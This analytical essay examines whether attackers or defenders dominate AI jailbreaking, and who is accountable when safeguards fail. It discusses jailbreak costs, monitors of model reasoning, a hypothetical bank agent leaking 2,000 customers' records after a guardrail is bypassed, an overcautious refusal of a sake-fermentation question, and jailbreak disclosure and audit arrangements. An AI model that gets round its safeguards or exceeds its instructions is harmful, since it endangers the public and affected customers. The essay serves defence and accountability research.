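Bans are a weak deterrent if new accounts are easy to get. Adam Gleave, who co-founded and runs FAR.AI, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that everyone he knows in China has an Anthropic account, even though Anthropic bars people there from opening one. Banned attackers can buy access from resellers.

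Gleave suggests asking for a minimum deposit instead of an identity document. A deposit that counts towards future use costs honest customers little if they would have spent the money anyway, while an attacker loses the deposit each time they are banned. A deposit also protects privacy better than a passport check. But a $500 deposit would be a lot for a student, and a thief could pay it with someone else's card.

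The other condition that favours defenders is that attackers have limited skill. Gleave says that his team takes weeks to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's or Anthropic's best-defended models, and that a persistent expert with enough money can still do it. A terrorist group with no such expert may give up or settle for a less harmful plan, unless someone has published a jailbreak that still works.

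### When the contest favours attackers

Bans and repairs do not work on open-weight models, because attackers can run their own copies in private. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Gleave is more hopeful about removing dangerous material from a model's training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight model gpt-oss. An attacker who breaks such a model's safeguards can then get less of that material from it.

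A strong defence also achieves less if a rival model with similar abilities is easier to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker could get help with a chemical weapon from Grok 4.5 for about $100, so doubling the cost of breaking the best-defended model would not slow that attacker down.

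The AI model with the weakest safeguards may not be as useful to an attacker as a better-defended one. If only the best-defended model can design a working attack, its safeguards still protect the public from attacks that other models can't design. That protection shrinks as the other models improve. An attacker who has to try several models also gives several companies a chance to notice, although they would need to share what they saw.

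Defence is hardest when an attacker needs only one success. In the repeated-attempt model, an attacker has a 9% chance of getting one harmful answer before being banned. If a project needs five answers, and each takes a new jailbreak, the chance of getting all five from one account is roughly one in 160,000. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because the attacker can reuse it to get the other four answers. Davies therefore distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which help with harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model, from tricks that make a model write something offensive once.

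Some harms take only one answer or one action. Gleave says that when the podcast host's AI assistant messaged him, he was tempted to ask it for the host's most embarrassing email. If such a request worked once, banning the sender or fixing the assistant would not make the email private again. Clymer and colleagues admit that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, or when the harm comes too quickly for the developer to respond.

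### Whether guardrails deter anyone

Schulhoff says it is "not true at all" at present that guardrails deter attackers by slowing them down, because participants in his live red-teaming contests kept going until they got through, even if it took a bit longer.

These contests are weak evidence about deterrence because they cannot show how many real attackers give up. The organisers invite people to attack, so participants have no reason to fear a ban or the police. In the model, *d* is zero, and anyone who keeps trying will succeed. People who enter a jailbreaking contest probably also enjoy the challenge. A criminal who wants a working tool may resent the delay, though someone set on mass murder may be more persistent than any contestant.

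Gleave once shared much of Schulhoff's pessimism. In 2023 his organisation warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that even very advanced AI systems were likely to remain exploitable. One reason was that attackers could defeat game-playing programs far better than any human. Gleave discussed similar weaknesses in superhuman Go programs and GPT-4 in *Exploitable by Default*, a March 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution.

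He had worked on the problem for a decade and had argued for most of that time that attackers had the advantage. By mid-2026 he had changed his mind about one kind of attack, in which someone tries to get detailed help with a harmful project over many exchanges. He now thinks defenders have the advantage against this kind of attack if they use the right technology.

One of his reasons is that the attacker's task has changed. Researchers used to study attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker had to cause only one error and could do it by adding a little noise to a picture. An attacker who wants help with a weapon has to make a model understand the harmful aim and cooperate for thousands of tokens, while several monitors look for signs of trouble. Gleave says that models often reveal the harmful plan in their written reasoning even after a jailbreak has worked, which gives a monitor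 another chance to stop the attack.

Gleave's change of mind is an expert's judgement based on incomplete evidence. FAR.AI's leaderboard left out adaptive attacks, which are the most likely to prove him wrong. Gleave himself warns that probes can make defences fail together if they rely on the same activations.

Schulhoff and Gleave disagree less than their slogans suggest, because they are mostly talking about different products. In *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, from Lenny's Newsletter, Schulhoff criticises the guardrails that companies buy. A company that adds one to another developer's model cannot ban an attacker from using that model elsewhere. Schulhoff accepts that the developer can prevent some harm from its own model. He also says that stopping a model from giving out weapons information is easier than protecting an agent, because a developer can tell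 a model never to discuss bombs but can't tell an email assistant never to send email.

Gleave is much less hopeful about dual-use requests. A developer can protect a model against biological misuse by having it refuse anything near the subject, though this causes some silly refusals. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system classified the question as biology and passed it to a less capable model. Developers cannot restrict computer security requests as broadly, because attack tools resemble ordinary software and programmers are among their most important customers.

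Gleave expects some misuse to get through, and sees safeguards mainly as a way to gain time for other protections. Software companies could use the time to rewrite vulnerable programs, but hospitals that take more than a year to install updates would have to install them much faster. He thinks defenders could eventually gain the advantage in computer security. He is more worried about biology, because even if AI speeds up the design of a vaccine, people will still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients.

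## Who answers when a defence fails

When misuse gets past a safeguard, engineers can look for the fault, but the people harmed by the misuse may want an explanation and compensation. In Bovens's terms, they need an actor who must answer to a forum, such as a court, and may face consequences. After an AI safeguard fails, several parties could be that actor, and each can blame another.

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent. One company developed the AI model, another sold the bank a guardrail, and the bank gave the agent access to its records. A user gets past the guardrail and takes the account details of 2,000 customers.

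| Possible actor | What it controlled | Who can question it | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The attack | Police and a criminal court | A fine or prison |
| Bank | Which records the agent could open | Customers, a regulator, a court | Damages, fines, orders to change |
| Security vendor | The guardrail and its updates | Mainly the bank | Loss of the contract, damages up to any agreed limit |
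| Model developer | The model's training, and bans on accounts | The bank, and in some places a regulator | Loss of business, limited damages, sometimes fines |

The customers bear most of the harm, but their only contract is with the bank, and they may never learn who made the guardrail. The bank can question the vendor and the developer. It might prefer to settle with them quietly, because a public dispute would reveal how carelessly it had set up the agent.

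### How responsibility disperses

Nissenbaum wrote about this difficulty in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. She identified four barriers to holding people responsible for the harm their computers do. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisit these barriers for machine learning. All four could arise at the bank.

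Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "many hands". The developer trained the model, the vendor chose the guardrail's threshold, one bank employee switched the guardrail from blocking to annotating, and another gave the agent access to more records than it needed. Each choice might have been harmless without the others, so nobody feels responsible for the result.

Software companies can also excuse a failure by saying that bugs are unavoidable. This excuse is unusually good for guardrail vendors, because experts keep finding ways past even the best defences. If an attacker spent 30 hours inventing a new jailbreak, the vendor may have done all that anyone could reasonably expect. But the excuse does not cover a jailbreak that had been public for three months, because the vendor had time to block it.

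Another barrier is blaming the computer. "The agent exceeded its instructions" may accurately describe what happened at the bank, but it leaves out who let the agent open 2,000 accounts. Nissenbaum called the last barrier "ownership without liability", meaning that companies own and sell software while denying responsibility for the damage it does.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone, is only one part of answering for a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse liability with responsibility in general. The vendor could pay the bank under a confidential settlement without ever explaining what went wrong, or publish a frank explanation and pay nothing.

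### Penalties as a form of security

The computer scientist Butler Lampson has argued that security in the physical world depends more on deterrence than on locks. Many people who could break into a house don't, because the police might catch them and a court might punish them. Lampson thought computer security also needed deterrence, which requires being able to identify attackers.

Identity checks and logs help hold attackers accountable, but many attackers are out of reach. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft, and courts could do little about it. Penalties may work better on companies that could have prevented an attack, because they have addresses, assets and reputations.

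How much a vendor must pay when its product fails affects how much care it takes. Suppose a vendor can spend £1 million on testing that reduces the chance of a serious failure from 20% to 5%, and that such a failure would cost its customers £10 million. The testing is worth doing because it prevents £1.5 million of losses on average. A vendor that had to pay for the whole loss would do it. But if its contracts limit what it pays to £2 million, the testing saves it only £300,000 on average, and a vendor that cared only about money would skip it.

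Fear of losing customers might still persuade the vendor to test. But buyers often can't tell a careless vendor from a careful one until something goes wrong, and sometimes they stay with the careless vendor even then.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that it calls "AI-native". On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million.

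Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, alleging that it had released the update with hardly any testing and without trying it on a few computers first. Delta also said it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's old computer systems for the slow recovery and filed its own lawsuit. Both could be partly right, since Delta's systems could have prolonged a crash that CrowdStrike caused.

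The contract between Delta and CrowdStrike limits each party's liability and excludes indirect losses. In August 2024 a lawyer for CrowdStrike put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (Associated Press, 2024). That is under 2% of what Delta says it lost.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to continue, Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta can try to prove gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. Delta presumably alleges it partly because courts often refuse to let a contract excuse it. But the judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond those in the contract, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

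The judge cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". People who hold a company to account want this kind of candour, but here it helped the other side in court. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that their executives should say less.

The case is still far from a verdict. In its report for the quarter that ended in April 2026, CrowdStrike said that discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other, was continuing. In June 2025, a federal court dismissed the claims of passengers whose flights Delta and other airlines had delayed or cancelled, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. According to a CrowdStrike statement, the first court ruled that federal airline law overrides state-law claims about airline services, even when the defendant is not an airline. The courts therefore did not rule on whether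 CrowdStrike had been careless.

A court dismissed a shareholder lawsuit in January 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. By April 2026, the company had recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage, net of insurance. Its revenue in the last three months of that period was $1.39 billion. Its insurers fully cover the settlement offers it made to some customers.

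Some victims may have recovered their money without a trial. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer refuses to pay for United Airlines' losses from the outage because, it says, third parties have already compensated the airline in full. If the insurer is right, United was compensated without the public learning much about who was at fault.

CrowdStrike's contract terms are common. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs a security company, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages. A customer that sues and wins may spend more on lawyers than it recovers. A guardrail vendor with similar terms would have much the same protection from liability if its product let an attacker through.

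There are good arguments for a cap on a vendor's liability. One faulty update can hit thousands of customers on the same day, and a vendor that owed them all their losses might go bankrupt and pay very little. A customer also knows better than the vendor how much depends on each of its computers, and can prepare for a failure. But these arguments don't justify a cap so low that the vendor gains little from careful testing. A contract could set a higher cap for failures the vendor could easily have avoided, such as sending an untested update to every customer at once.

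Vendors can also offer a guarantee. CrowdStrike gives users of one of its services a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach, and has insured itself against claims. It reports no material costs from the warranty and its other promises to compensate customers. This could mean breaches are rare or the terms are narrow, so a buyer would have to read the conditions.

### Examiners inside AI companies

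The failure of CrowdStrike's update was obvious to everyone because computers stopped working, but weak safeguards at an AI developer can stay hidden for months. An outside body cannot ask good questions about those safeguards unless somebody gets access to the company's internal evidence. Several companies began to offer such access in 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has the closest access so far. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive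 information.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested the redaction rules. It is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about a failed safeguard. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

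METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence means. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from some stated exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

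Access can still reveal things that a company's public statements leave out. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up that AI had brought to its research at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that METR could read. The central estimate in that version was just below two, with a figure above two also considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

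METR has also published unwelcome conclusions about risk. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's assessment of the danger from misaligned models, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It added that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. A month later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the July models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

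METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model. A bad finding can embarrass the company, and customers, journalists or regulators may then put pressure on it. Bovens would count this as a consequence, but Anthropic mostly decides what to change.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

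The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors over a report it dislikes, and the regulator can order the bank to change. Anthropic, however, chose METR and could end the arrangement, although doing so after a critical report would look bad.

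The doubts about METR's independence are weaker because it has published criticism of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the research assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. But the assessment team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. A team that small could easily miss something, even if every member is independent.

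OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four groups are harder to fool than one, and they may notice different problems. Like METR at Anthropic, they can publish a bad finding but cannot punish the company for it.

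The US government now expects AI companies more generally to use outside auditors. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so they may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

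The companies will hire these auditors themselves, and how much the public sees will probably depend on their contracts. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that fails an audit will not automatically face a penalty. The government can still apply pressure in other ways, as it did in June when it restricted access to Claude Fable 5. A company might take a bad audit seriously for that reason, even without a fine, but nobody can predict what the government would do.

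### A safe way to report jailbreaks

Unlike embedded examiners, many people who discover failures work outside the company. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these people often have no safe way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper, who looks for jailbreaks himself, emailed one to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

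Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others.

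The developer also decides how serious each report is, usually by criteria it keeps secret. It has a reason to grade reports low, because it wants to advertise that its model withstood testing. In Bovens's terms, the developer is both the actor and the forum that judges it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to the silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that a victim could later use to show negligence. CrowdStrike's experience with its president's remark suggests this fear is reasonable. But if courts punish companies for knowing about a danger and not for ignoring reports of it, companies will prefer not to know.

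They ask developers to narrow the confidentiality agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with one another. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. A researcher who finds a jailbreak sends it to the clearinghouse, which checks who the researcher is.
2. Specialists grade it by one public standard, whichever company's model it affects.
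3. The clearinghouse tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time.
4. The developers get a limited period to repair their models before the researcher may describe the work publicly.
5. The clearinghouse pays the researcher from a fund supplied by the developers, and publishes how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

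Computer security has worked in a similar way for decades. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has accepted reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs since 1988. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain the reasoning in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, because someone else can still find it. Publishing it before a repair exists may help attackers, so researchers usually tell the maker privately and publish later.

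Google objects that jailbreaks need long-term work and do not suit such programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. After a repair, they would let researchers publish a general description but keep the full prompts and the harmful answers secret. This reduces the danger, though a skilled attacker might learn something from the description.

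A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, so a thief who broke into it could do more damage than one who broke into a single developer. It would be a trusted component in the engineering sense, and would need strong security and careful staff.

The proposal would also benefit people in its authors' line of work. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments, and he sits on METR's board. Still, one programme suggests that openness is practical. After the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic began accepting reports from anyone of cybersecurity jailbreaks for that model, without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may warn other developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and does not cover weapons, but it resembles the first part of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. They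 think government pressure led Anthropic to open it.

### Laws for the people behind AI systems

Voluntary arrangements leave a lot of control with the company being examined. Schneier expects companies to underinvest in protecting other people. He wants laws that set minimum security standards, require companies to disclose how they train and use their systems, and limit how far those systems may spy on users or manipulate them. The government would need to be able to detect violations and impose penalties large enough to change companies' behaviour.

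He wants these duties to fall on people and corporations, and complains that countries regulate the AI systems instead. This is not entirely fair to the EU's AI Act, which is organised around types of AI system but places legal duties on the companies that supply and use them, and those companies can be fined. It is harder to divide responsibility among several companies, as in the case of the bank.

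A law could give each company a duty over what it controls. The developer would have to investigate reports of jailbreaks, the vendor to test updates before releasing them, and the bank to limit what its agent can open. Customers could then claim from the bank without working out which company had made the decisive mistake, and the bank would have to recover the money from the others.

The law should also penalise concealment more heavily than honest failure. Otherwise, larger penalties could make companies less willing to look for flaws or keep records of them. A company that acknowledged a jailbreak and fixed it within a week could face a smaller penalty than one that ignored the email reporting it. This would weaken the motive to stay silent that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

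Legislators can also reduce accountability. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI backed away after public criticism, and Anthropic opposed the bill. Such a limit might encourage companies to offer useful products they would otherwise consider too risky, but it would also leave victims of a disaster to bear more of their own losses.

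Besides penalties, Schneier wants academics, nonprofit groups or governments to build public AI models, which would be accountable to voters as well as customers. These models would give people an alternative to a company they distrust, but they would not settle who is responsible when a safeguard fails, because a public body can be careless too.

### What technical tools can give a forum

A regulator investigating the bank would want to know what the user typed, whether the guardrail raised an alarm, which records the agent opened and who had chosen the settings. The regulator could find this out in an afternoon from good logs that an intruder could not alter, but without logs the vendor and the bank could argue about the facts for years.

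Tests can help the regulator judge whether a company took reasonable care. A vendor has a fair excuse if the same attack gets past every guardrail on sale, but a much weaker one if the attack fails against all its competitors. A regulator could reasonably ask Grok's developer why FAR.AI found its model so much cheaper to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A company cannot easily dismiss a poor result that other testers can reproduce. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

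But no measurement determines how much protection is enough. A stricter guardrail might have stopped the attack on the bank but also refused thousands of honest customers. Someone has to decide whether the bank struck a reasonable balance, what it owes the 2,000 people whose details it lost, and whether any manager should lose their job. Similarly, the web's certificate logs exposed faulty certificates, but browser makers had to decide whether to stop trusting the authority that issued them.

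Software can enforce some penalties once people have agreed on them. The bank's contract might require the vendor to pay £50,000 automatically if a publicly known jailbreak still works after seven days. But if the two companies disagreed about whether the user's attack was a known jailbreak or a new one, an arbitrator or a court would have to decide.
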